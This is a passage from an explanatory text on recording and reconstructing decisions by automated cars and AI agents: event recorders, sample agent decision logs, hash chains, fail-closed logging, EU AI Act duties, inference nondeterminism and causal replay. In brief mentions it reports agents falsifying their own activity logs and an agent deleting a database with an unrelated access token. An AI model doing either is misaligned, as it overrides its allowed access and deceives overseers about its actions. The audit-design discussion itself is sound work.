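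UN Regulation 157 sets the best-known rule on handing control back to a person. It covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function, which it first allowed at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 130 km/h. When the driver must take over, the system issues a takeover request and keeps driving. It must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally a gentle stop, at least ten seconds after the request. The car may start the manoeuvre at once if there is a serious fault in the car or the system.

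The ten seconds are therefore the minimum time the car must wait for an unresponsive driver to take over, but a hazard may be less than ten seconds away when the car detects it. At 130 km/h a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds, which is farther than its sensors can usually identify an obstacle, and a barrier hidden by a bend or a lorry may become visible only when it is much closer. For known events, such as the end of a suitable stretch of motorway, the system can plan the request early. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the system to brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

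Xiaomi's system was not subject to this rule, because it was driver assistance and China does not apply the regulation. But the regulation does assign the last few seconds to the machine, because only the machine can react fast enough. The SU7's automatic emergency braking could not do this reliably. Xiaomi said it did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers.

### What the recorders store

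Cars may contain two kinds of legally defined recorder. An event data recorder saves measurements from just before and during an impact. An automated-driving recorder, which UN Regulation 157 calls a data storage system for automated driving, saves a list of changes in control between the driver and the automated system. Manufacturers usually keep far more detailed logs of their own.

| Record | Typical contents | Questions it leaves open |
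|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, accelerator, brake, seat belts and force of impact over a few seconds | What the driving system detected, and often whether it was on |
| Automated-driving recorder | Times when the system switched on or off, asked for a takeover, started an emergency manoeuvre or developed a serious fault | What the sensors picked up, and why the system acted when it did |
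| Manufacturer's own log | Camera and sensor data, object labels, predicted paths and planned actions | Why a learned component produced a particular label |

US rules have long required event data recorders to log a car's speed twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. In December 2024, NHTSA increased this to ten times a second for 20 seconds in future vehicles. Such a recorder in the Tempe car would have logged its speed and late braking, but not the system's changing classifications of the pedestrian. It might not have saved the data permanently, because a collision with a pedestrian can be too weak to set off the airbags, as it was in Tempe.

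The automated-driving recorder shows whether the driver or the system was in control, which is what matters most in an argument over blame. Under Regulation 157, it also stores the reason for certain events and the software version, and it must hold at least 2,500 entries. Its timestamps may be off by up to a second. That is accurate enough to show that a driver spent ten seconds ignoring a request, but in a case like Xiaomi's, where the impact came two to four seconds after the warning, a one-second error could change the conclusion about whether the driver had a chance.

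The two standard legal recorders would not have revealed that Uber's software ignored Herzberg's earlier positions or that Cruise's car misclassified a frontal collision as a side collision. Those findings came from the companies' own logs and engineers. An investigator who has only the two recorders can establish who was driving and how fast, but can hardly assess the software's decision.

The manufacturer's log also has limits as evidence. The company decides what the log contains and how long to keep it, and after the Anhui crash Xiaomi chose which entries to publish. In Tempe, NTSB checked Uber's data on the car's movements against data from Volvo's separate control modules and found that they matched, but it had no second source for the object labels.

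### The rules on recording and reporting

The European Union has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. The United States regulates what they store but does not require carmakers to fit them. China has required them in new passenger cars since 2022. Its mandatory standard for automated-driving recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. That standard applies to cars at level 3 and above, so it would not have covered the SU7's driver assistance.

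The UN is also preparing a regulation that covers automated driving generally, whereas Regulation 157 covers a single function in detail. The responsible working party approved a draft in January 2026. The draft requires the manufacturer to present a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. It also provides for data recording, and for monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use. These provisions matter for learned systems because an approval test cannot include every scene a car will meet, and some faults will appear only in traffic.

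In the United States, a 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report specified crashes involving automated driving or level 2 driver assistance. When Cruise violated it, the order required a report within one day, an update on the tenth day and further updates when a company learned something important. An amendment in June 2025 extended the one-day deadline to five days. The longer deadline gives engineers more time to download and check the data, which Cruise's staff had not finished doing when they drafted their first press statement. But it also delays the regulator's response if hundreds of other cars on the road have the same fault.

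The reports contain a form and a written narrative but not the raw recordings, so their value depends on what the company chooses to describe. NHTSA could detect the omission in Cruise's narrative because it also had the video.

### A school-zone crash in 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo said that the child had come out from behind a tall parked vehicle and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact. Waymo also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

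The car's speed was recorded, but the figure for the human driver depends on assumptions. Waymo estimated how quickly a person in the same position, travelling at the same speed, would brake. A careful driver who saw children and parked cars outside a school might already have been travelling more slowly. To test the claim, investigators would need the sensor recordings to determine when the child first became visible, and Waymo's model to check its assumed reaction time.

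## Recording enough to reconstruct a decision

Designers must choose what a recorder stores before anyone knows what will go wrong. Carmakers have legal rules for their basic recorders, but the companies that supply and use AI agents mostly decide for themselves what to record. A sensible way to decide is to list the questions an investigator would ask, then identify the data needed to answer them.

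*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists eight questions an investigator will want to answer: why the agent acted, which information source, model, memory, permission and tool it used, who approved the action, and what changed as a result. An agent's memory consists of notes it keeps from one task to the next. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording each time an agent reads or changes these notes, because an attacker may have tampered with them.

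### A sample record

The table shows what a full record of the furniture maker's oak order might contain. All the details are fictional. For each field, the last column lists what nobody could establish if that field alone were missing.

| Field | Entry for the oak order | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | Timber task 2291 | Which of the night's log entries belong to this order |
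| Time | File arrived 02:14:07.3, order sent 02:14:08.6, supplier confirmed 02:14:09.3, by the firm's server clock | How much time there was to stop the order |
| Instruction | "Reorder timber when stock runs low", from the owner, 3 May | Whether the agent went beyond its task |
| Exact input | Warehouse file with the line "oak, 12" and no unit | Whether the file was wrong or the agent misread it |
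| Retrieved documents | Supplier's price list, with a discount from 40,000 boards | Where the figure of 40,000 may have come from |
| Memory | Note from October: "oak often runs out before Christmas" | Whether an earlier task influenced this one |
| Model and software version | Model release 5.1, agent software 4.2, standing instructions version 7 | Which system to test, and whether a recent update had changed it |
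| Settings and random seed | Temperature 0.7, seed 5512 | Whether a repeat run differs only by chance |
| Output | Proposed order for 40,000 boards | Whether the model chose the quantity |
| Tool call | Request to the supplier for 40,000 boards | What the firm's software actually sent |
| Permission | Owner granted a purchasing account on 3 May, with no spending cap | Who allowed the agent to place an order of this size |
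| Checks and approvals | No limit in force, no approval required; email to the buyer at 02:14:10, opened at 07:52 | Whether a safeguard failed or never existed |
| Outcome | Supplier's confirmation, price and terms | Whether the order took effect and what it cost |

The settings matter because a language model chooses each word partly at random. The temperature controls how random the choice is, and the seed is the number the software starts from to generate its random choices.

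The output and the tool call can differ. If the model had proposed 4,000 boards and the ordering software had added a zero, the fault would lie in the software. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) therefore stores the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran.

Firms can easily forget to record the case number and the version of each retrieved document. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes AI agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system logged its tool calls, but nobody could match them to the applicants' cases. An outdated policy had also stayed in the document store, so the agents kept demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. The company found both problems through internal audits and by observing the system in use, while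 attack tests revealed neither.

The permission field becomes more complicated when one agent delegates to another. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that authorisation software typically keeps only the most recent caller. If the owner instructs a planning agent, which instructs an ordering agent, the log names only the ordering agent. Tallam would record the whole chain and give the last agent only the powers that every earlier party in the chain also held.

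According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an empty field may mean that nothing happened, that the recorder missed the event, or that an older version of the format stored it differently. The oak record therefore contains "no approval required" instead of a blank. It should also distinguish information the firm withheld from information the firm never captured. Recording more does not always help, because a log of every word the model generates contains thousands of entries but does not show where one decision ends and the next begins.

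Nobody has settled how much information is enough to reconstruct a decision. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent record the state of the world at each decision, the options it considered and its justifications, but acknowledges that people may disagree about what is relevant and that the answer may change. Before the oak order, the furniture maker would hardly have thought to record units. Storing each input exactly as it arrived avoids having to guess which details will matter.

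The agent's reasoning is the most disputed item. Several proposals include it in the record, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out. They argue that its form varies between models, that it may contain private or proprietary information, and that providers' contracts may forbid customers from logging it. These are good reasons not to rely on the reasoning, but weaker reasons to discard it where the contract allows recording. If the agent had written "discount from 40,000" before ordering, the owner would at least have a possible explanation to test.

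### From the ethical black box to agent logs

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and internal status. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supported the idea but left open what to record, how often, over what period and how to protect privacy.

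The project that followed built and tested recorders for two small robots, e-puck and MIRO, according to Robohub's *a draft open standard for an ethical black box* (2022). *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) then set out a draft standard for robots that interact with people. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. Another gives the number of entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. The remaining records hold operational data, such as camera images, the position the controller demanded from a motor and the position the motor reached. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

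The draft makes almost all the operational data optional, including the robot's decisions and the reasons for them, so an investigator could be unable to tell why the robot moved even if its recorder complied with the draft. Each record includes a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents. This reveals accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because anyone who alters the record can calculate a new checksum.

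When the recorder is full, it overwrites its oldest entries. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. These periods are usually long enough for a crash, which people notice at once. They would be useless for the credit agents, whose outdated policy could affect customers long before an auditor checked. Logs for AI agents therefore need to cover months, and somebody could alter them in that time.

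### How a hash chain reveals tampering

A log that its owner can quietly edit is weak evidence. A hash chain makes edits visible. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short number, called its hash, and even a small change to the record should produce a different hash. In a chain, each hash also depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Here recordᵢ is the i-th record, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function and h₀ is an agreed starting value.

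A toy function shows how this works. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the new record, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. With a starting value of 1, three records from the oak order give these hashes:

| Record | Calculation before dividing by 997 | Hash | Hash if someone changes record 2 to 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stock reading: 12 | 7 × 1 + 12 = 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 2. Boards ordered: 40,000 | 7 × 19 + 40,000 = 40,133 | 253 | 145 |
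| 3. Boards confirmed: 40,000 | 7 × 253 + 40,000 = 41,771 | 894 | 138 |

Suppose an employee changes the second record to 4,000 boards. The stored hash is still 253, but the altered record hashes to 145. If the employee replaces the stored hash too, the third record no longer matches its own hash. Hiding the change therefore requires recalculating every later hash, which is easy for someone who controls the whole log. The change can then be detected only if an outsider has kept a copy of the original final hash, 894.

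A record hashed with the toy function is easy to falsify, because an order for 40,997 boards gives the same hash as one for 40,000. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which is designed to make it impractical to find a different record with the same hash.

Depositing a hash with an outsider is called anchoring. The furniture maker could do this by emailing the latest hash to its accountant every night. *aiAuthZ* (2026) acknowledges that without an anchor, an administrator could rewrite the entire log undetected.

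Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections on a simulated log of 10,000 events. A plain hash chain revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried. It missed changes to the last event because no later hash depended on it. They closed this gap by grouping events into batches of 100 and calculating one hash per batch. Publishing those hashes on a public blockchain also revealed whether somebody had prepared two conflicting versions of the log. They estimate that publishing the hashes costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network. A blockchain is most useful when the parties have no outsider they both trust. Otherwise, the researchers write, a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper.

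Making a log tamper-evident adds little delay. The full system took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. In *AuditWeave* (2026), hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding an item to a plain list, but one processor core could still record about 44,600 events a second. A call to a model typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so neither delay is likely to matter.

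### What a hash chain cannot prove

A hash chain cannot prove that a record was true when written. If the oak-buying agent writes "buyer approved" when the buyer has not approved the purchase, the chain preserves the false entry. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that agents under evaluation falsified their own activity logs in July.

Something outside the agent's control should therefore write the record. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design in which the agent writes its own account while three separate programs record its tool connections, commands and file changes. Another program then scores how well the agent's account matches those records. For human approvals, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action. Even with these measures, an attacker who controls the computer running the recorder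 can make it write false entries from then on.

A chain also can't prove that the log is complete. If the recorder had stored the stock reading and the supplier's confirmation but never received the order, it would have linked those two records and the chain would still have passed every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals because an action that bypasses their recorder leaves no entry. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database with an access token from an unrelated file, so a recorder attached only to its approved tools could have missed the deletion. The best check is a record that somebody else keeps. The furniture maker can look for orders on the supplier's list and payments on the bank's list that are missing from its own log.

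### No decision without a record

A recorder can also miss events because it breaks down, and designers disagree about whether the agent should then carry on without a record (fail-open) or stop (fail-closed). *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a fail-open recorder for AI agents, while *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests a fail-closed service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call. The service writes its decision to a database before it answers, and if it cannot write, it gives no decision.

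| Scheme | Completeness | Protection against tampering | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | No promise that every event reaches the recorder | Hash chain, batch hashes and a public anchor | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | If recording fails, the agent continues and leaves a gap | Digital signature, trusted timestamp and an append-only log | By design, a recording fault never stops the agent |
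| Shaw | No answer without a stored decision | Hash chain with signed checkpoints | About 13 milliseconds per decision, and a limit of roughly 58 decisions a second for each customer |

Shaw sent the service 155,946 requests in 70 runs, most of which included a deliberate fault such as a crashed database, a broken network connection or a full disk. A separate program kept its own list of the answers and compared it with the chain. The chain contained all 125,112 decisions that the service returned.

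To confirm that this check could detect a loss, Shaw changed a setting so that the database reported a record as saved before it reached the disk. Crashes then erased seven decisions that the service had already sent. Every chain still passed verification, because the lost records were the newest and losing them only shortened the chains.

The experiment ran on one laptop, Shaw wrote both the service and the program that checked it, and the faults imitated accidents, not sabotage. The experiment is still good evidence that a log can pass its integrity check after losing records, because this happened in all five runs with the weaker setting.

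The chain also lists some actions that may never have happened. The service recorded 287 decisions for requests that received no answer, and 4,548 answers arrived after the two seconds that the agent's software normally waits. An investigator who finds "allowed" in the chain therefore needs the outcome field, or the supplier's records, to establish that the action took place.

Fail-closed recording is much slower than adding a hash. When traffic was light, writing the record took about 45% of the service's time per decision. The service can add only one record at a time to each customer's chain, so it slows down when its database is far away. When Shaw delayed messages between the service and its database by 50 milliseconds in each direction, the service delivered only about one decision a second.

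Under a fail-closed rule, a recorder failure also stops the system. When the database crashed, the service refused nearly every request until the database came back. That is acceptable for timber, which can wait until morning, but not for a hospital program that flags urgent scans. Shaw describes another system, Tracekit, that sets the rule for each type of tool. Some tools stop when recording fails, while others continue and the system later adds a signed note of the gap. This arrangement is better, with the strict rule applied to actions that are irreversible and can wait. Firms have to choose the strict rule deliberately, since even Shaw's service is fail-open by default.

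### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets the main logging duties for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties, like the human oversight duties in Article 14, apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

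The articles are much less specific than the sample record. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the articles prescribe no fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation between agents. The articles also do not require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection. A log of only times and outputs might satisfy a lenient reading of Article 12 and still leave most of the eight questions unanswered.

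Six months is short for a fault that develops slowly. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the period may run out before anyone notices an attack prepared in small steps. Lawsuits take even longer. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* gave its verdict more than six years after the crash. Six months is only the minimum, and firms whose decisions people may dispute years later have good reason to keep records longer.

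Some other laws indirectly require particular information to be recorded. A US lender that rejects an applicant must give the main reasons, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Guda and colleagues found that no agent software in their system produced records good enough to meet this requirement. The decision was spread over several agents, so the researchers had to record the messages between agents as well as the calls to the model.

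International standards could fill in the missing detail. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. Work specifically on agents is less advanced. Shaw reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has only drafts by individual contributors. One draft would require a record before any high-risk action. Another recommends that software that only observes an agent should generally fail open, meaning that the agent can continue if the software fails.

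### Reasons to record less

Storage is a minor obstacle to keeping fuller text logs. A system that makes 1,200 decisions an hour, day and night, makes about 5.3 million in six months. At 512 bytes each, the records would take up 2.7 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If each decision also relied on a megabyte of documents, the total would be about 5.3 terabytes, though the firm could reduce this by storing each document only once. Video and sensor data take up far more space, which is why vehicles and robots overwrite theirs.

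Privacy is a stronger objection, because a complete record of an agent's inputs may put medical letters, salaries or passwords in one place where a thief can find them. EU data protection law also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, which seems incompatible with a chain that nobody can alter.

Designers get round this by encrypting each record's contents, storing them separately and putting only a hash in the chain. Destroying the key makes the contents unreadable, but the chain can still be verified. *aiAuthZ* uses this method to erase old contents while preserving proof of what the system decided. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' version, each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events can read only those three. They caution that this works only with an operator's cooperation, since a court could demand the master key. They also caution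 that whether destroying keys satisfies data protection law depends on the circumstances.

Erasure still removes evidence. If the furniture maker destroys the key to the stored warehouse file, it can use the hash to confirm that a copy from the warehouse is genuine, but it cannot recreate the file from the hash. A firm should therefore erase names and addresses early where it can, and keep for longer the details its decisions depended on.

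A firm may reasonably fear creating evidence against itself. The "collision snapshot" that Tesla's car sent to the company helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, and the oak record would show that the owner gave the agent an account with no spending cap. But it would also show that the warehouse file gave no unit, which could shift some of the blame to whoever supplied the warehouse software. Without the record, the firm could only assert this. *Who Can Say No?* argues that a company with good records can deploy AI quickly because it can defend every decision. That is persuasive for careful companies, but careless ones have more to gain from sparse logs, so letting each firm decide how much to record would produce the worst records where investigators need them most.

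### Who holds which evidence

One organisation rarely holds every field. Jankov and Piernot (2026) observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Firms that connect to an outside AI service commonly log its inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the retrieved documents or the configuration. The provider may also update the model without the customer noticing, so a system tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

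In the oak case, the furniture maker has the owner's instruction, the permission, the emails to the buyer and perhaps the warehouse file. The provider has the model version, the settings, the seed and any standing instructions it keeps secret from customers. The company behind the warehouse software knows why the unit changed, and the timber supplier knows what order it received. If its creditors demand an explanation, the furniture maker has to answer for a quantity that the provider's model chose, while the provider holds most of the information about that model.

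If a tamper-evident log stores a hash of the provider's record on a public blockchain, the hash can prove that the record existed on a certain date, but it does not oblige the provider to hand the record over. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the parties need a separate agreement on who stores the record's contents and who may see them. A court may be able to order disclosure, but only of records that still exist.

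The furniture maker can deal with much of this before it switches the agent on. Its contract could require the provider to state the exact model version with every answer, announce updates, keep the settings and seeds for an agreed period, and release the entries for a disputed order within days. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, but it can still record everything that passes between its own systems and the provider's, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder does. This would capture the stock figure the agent sent to the model and the order that came back, but nothing that happened on the provider's side.

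## Running the decision again

With a decision record, investigators can run the system again to see whether it repeats the harmful action and whether changing one thing prevents it. In the oak case, the furniture maker and the provider would have to pool their evidence or hire somebody they both trust. The procedure has five steps:

1. The provider sets aside the exact model, agent software, standing instructions and settings that the agent used that night, so that no later update alters them.
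2. The investigator restores the original warehouse file, price list and memory notes, and replaces the supplier's ordering system with a simulation. Otherwise the replay could buy another 40,000 boards.
3. The agent runs again from the same starting point, hundreds of times if its choices are partly random. The investigator resets the simulation after each run.
4. The investigator compares the results with the record.
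5. The investigator changes one thing, such as adding the missing unit to the warehouse file, and repeats the runs. Changing the price list at the same time would make it impossible to tell which change mattered.

Restoring the agent's surroundings is often the hardest step. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent contacts its real tools again, from a controlled replay, in which it receives stored or simulated responses. If a live rerun produces a smaller order, the agent may have behaved differently or the supplier may have changed its prices. A controlled replay rules out the price change, but there is no stored response for a request the agent didn't make on the night, such as the price of ash.

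*RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) counts a changed replay as supported only if the recorded outputs cover everything the alternative path depends on. *Proof of Execution* (2026) sorts what a run depends on into calculations that anyone can repeat, material such as files that needs a saved copy, and unpredictable influences that nobody captured, which no replay can restore.

Investigators also have to decide what counts as the same result. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs of AI models on simulated financial tasks. In the task of dealing with faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three attempts on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Given a trade with a negative price, it chose to quarantine the record in all three attempts, but called the tool that alerts a person in only one. That difference would matter more than the matching decisions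 in a dispute about whether anybody received a warning.

The logs in these experiments also contained an error that could mislead an investigator. They listed a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the software never sent that setting to the provider. A record should therefore include the request as sent, not only the intended settings.

### Why a replay may differ

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cautions that even a complete record does not guarantee an identical replay. The most obvious reason is the random choice of words. Reusing the recorded seed repeats the choice only if the model gives every possible word exactly the same probability as before. In practice, answers vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable word instead of choosing at random.

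The variation comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because each 1,004 rounds down to 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up to 1,010

A model performs an enormous number of additions to produce each word. Rounding differences in these additions are usually harmless, but they can change which word ranks first when two are almost equally probable. If that happens, the model generates every later word from a different text.

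*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the variation in language models' answers to changes in batch size, the number of users' requests that a server processes together. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes because that is faster. Many engineers blamed parallel processing, in which thousands of small processors finish in an unpredictable order. The paper rejects this explanation for language models because repeating the same large matrix multiplication on the same chip 1,000 times gives identical results. An answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment, even though none of their text reaches the model's answer. A customer cannot record the batch size because only the provider knows it.

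Different chips and software versions also affect rounding. Yuan et al. (2025) measured these effects in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* and reduced them by calculating with more digits while storing the model in its usual compact form.

Sometimes the original system no longer exists. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that providers update models without announcing it and change how they route requests. If the provider has deleted the version that ordered the oak, running its successor shows only how the successor behaves. A customer who expects disputes should therefore ask the provider to keep retired versions as well as logs.

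### One prompt, a thousand times

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). At the 103rd token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

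Both are true, so this difference was harmless. But an agent that assigns almost equal probability to two order quantities could switch between them for the same reason.

The company then replaced the routines that add up numbers with versions that add them in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version. The improved version took about 60% longer than the standard software, though the company had made little effort to optimise it.

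Later work has reduced the overhead. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, adopted the approach the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). But *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a reproducible answer could slow down every other request in its batch, cutting output by 56%. It instead proposes generating text the fast way, checking the answers that must be reproducible, and redoing any part that fails the check. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard routines but always fills the batch to 256 places while generating text, which wastes computing power when few people are using the service.

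Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only how busy the server was altered the standard software's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems. Their method for making runs reproducible adds the least computing time of any so far. Many fast routines already give the same result in any batch, so the method fixes only the settings through which the batch influences the choice of routine. On two models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing reproducible modes. With so small a slowdown, computing time is a weak excuse for not offering reproducible runs for high-stakes decisions. A replay must use the same fixed settings, so the decision record should include them.

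Results may still vary in a mode that its makers call deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) require bit-for-bit identical results whenever the prompt, the seed (the starting point for random choices) and the configuration are the same. They tested the reproducible modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program. Most configurations passed every test with one Llama model, but every configuration failed some tests with a Gemma model. The results changed when, for example, the software split a prompt differently or reused stored calculations from an earlier request. Qin and colleagues' own program, which has a machine-checked proof of consistency, passed all 5,488 comparisons but is slower than the standard software. Image generators have the same batch problem even with a fixed seed, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no known fix that has been evaluated for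 them.

### Checking an answer without reproducing it exactly

If runs are exactly reproducible, running the model again is enough to check a disputed answer. Any difference in the output means that the provider did not run what it claimed. *EigenAI* (2026) bases its method for settling disputes on this comparison.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that tolerates rounding differences. The checker runs the claimed model on the recorded text with the same seed and works out which token it would have chosen at each point. If the provider used the claimed model and settings, over 98% of tokens match, and the rest are usually near ties. Larger or more frequent differences suggest another model or other settings. The method reliably detected a compressed version of a model within 300 tokens. It could show whether the provider used the model version in its log, but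 not why that model ordered so much oak.

The checker needs a copy of the model, which a provider may refuse to hand over. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof would let the provider prove that it ran the model correctly without disclosing the model. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that, for a 2,000-token answer, one stage of such a proof would take about 23 days and another about 18 days.

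### Finding a cause when the system is random

If the agent's choices are random, one replay proves little, so investigators have to compare rates across many runs. Suppose they suspect that the order was influenced by a discount in the supplier's price list that began at 40,000 boards. They run the agent 200 times with the original list and 200 times with the discount removed, and count the orders for 40,000 boards or more in each set.

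| Price list | Harmful orders | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the discount | 14 of 200 | 7% | About 4% to 11% |
| Without the discount | 2 of 200 | 1% | About 0.3% to 3.6% |

The intervals show which true rates are reasonably compatible with the counts. An investigator who ran the original list only once would have had a 93% chance of seeing a normal order and might have wrongly cleared the agent. Even 200 replays with no harmful orders would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%.

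The risk ratio compares the two rates:

risk ratio = 7% ÷ 1% = 7

share of harmful orders due to the discount = (7% − 1%) ÷ 7% = 1 − 1/7 ≈ 86%

Put differently, about two of the 14 harmful orders would have happened anyway, and the discount accounts for the other 12.

This conclusion assumes that the replays resemble the original night in every respect that affects the rates, including the model version. It also assumes that each run is independent, with the agent carrying no notes from one to the next, and that the two sets of runs differ only in the discount. Deleting a line also shortens the list, so the investigators should run a third set with an irrelevant line deleted, like the placebo in the experiment on the simulated online retailer.

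The calculation also assumes that the measured rates are the true ones, which is risky with only two harmful orders in the second set. The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.6 to 30, so the discount's share could be as low as 38% or as high as 97%. If the rates stayed the same over 2,000 runs of each kind, the range would narrow to between 77% and 91%. Simulated runs don't take much compute, so investigators have little reason to stop at 200.

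Finally, the figure of exactly 86% depends on the assumption that removing the discount never causes the agent to place a harmful order. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity.

### What the replays establish about one night

The owner wants to know whether the discount caused one particular order, not how often discounts cause such orders. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, illustrate the difference with Ann, who takes an aspirin for a headache and recovers. In an imagined trial, 30% of people recover with aspirin and 12% without. That is enough to advise the next patient, but it only places the probability that aspirin cured Ann between 60% and 100%, because nobody can observe the same headache both with and without the pill.

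Dawid and colleagues give general limits for the probability of causation, PC, which is the chance that the harm would not have happened without the suspected cause:

max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, P(no harm without the cause) ÷ P(harm with the cause))

RR is the risk ratio and P is probability. For the oak order, the lower limit is 86%. The upper limit is 100%, because 99% divided by 7% is more than 1.

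The range comes from not knowing which runs would have ended in a harmful order without the discount. Each of the 200 runs with the discount can be paired with an imagined twin that has the same random draws but no discount. Two of the twins end in a harmful order. If both are twins of harmful runs, then 12 of the 14 harmful runs, or 86%, would have been harmless without the discount. If neither is, all 14 would have been. The totals are the same either way, so they cannot show whether monotonicity holds.

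A risk ratio above 2 therefore makes it more likely than not that the discount caused the order, given the other assumptions. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out that a ratio below 2 does not show that the discount probably didn't cause the order. If the agent placed harmful orders in 70% of runs with the discount and 40% without, the ratio would be 1.75, but the probability of causation would lie between 43% and 86%.

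Some people are reluctant to decide a single case from rates. *Causality and Association* (2007) discusses an accident involving a taxi of unknown colour. If three quarters of the taxis are blue, a blue one was probably responsible, but that seems a poor reason to blame the blue company. Replays test the same agent with the same price list, so they are better evidence than a count of taxis or Ann's trial, which had to rely on other people's headaches. But replays still measure a rate, and the agent made its decision only once.

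The result also depends on what replaces the suspected cause. Removing the discount, moving it to 4,000 boards and deleting the whole price list are different tests and may give different answers. A high probability for the discount does not rule out the warehouse file as a cause. If adding the missing unit to the file would also have prevented the order, both were causes, and their probabilities can add up to more than 100%.

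### Reusing the same random draws

If the record contains the seed and the software is exactly reproducible, investigators can rerun the decision without the discount, using the same random draws as that night. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to do this. If nobody kept the random numbers, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to work out numbers that could have produced the observed text and reuse them.

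The answer this gives about what would have happened depends on how the software turns random numbers into choices. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and, with the discount present, places a harmful order if the number is below 0.07. Without the discount, one version of the software might place a harmful order if the number is below 0.01, and another if it is above 0.99. Both versions would place harmful orders 7% of the time with the discount and 1% without it. If the original draw was 0.005, removing the discount would have prevented the order in the second version but not in the first.

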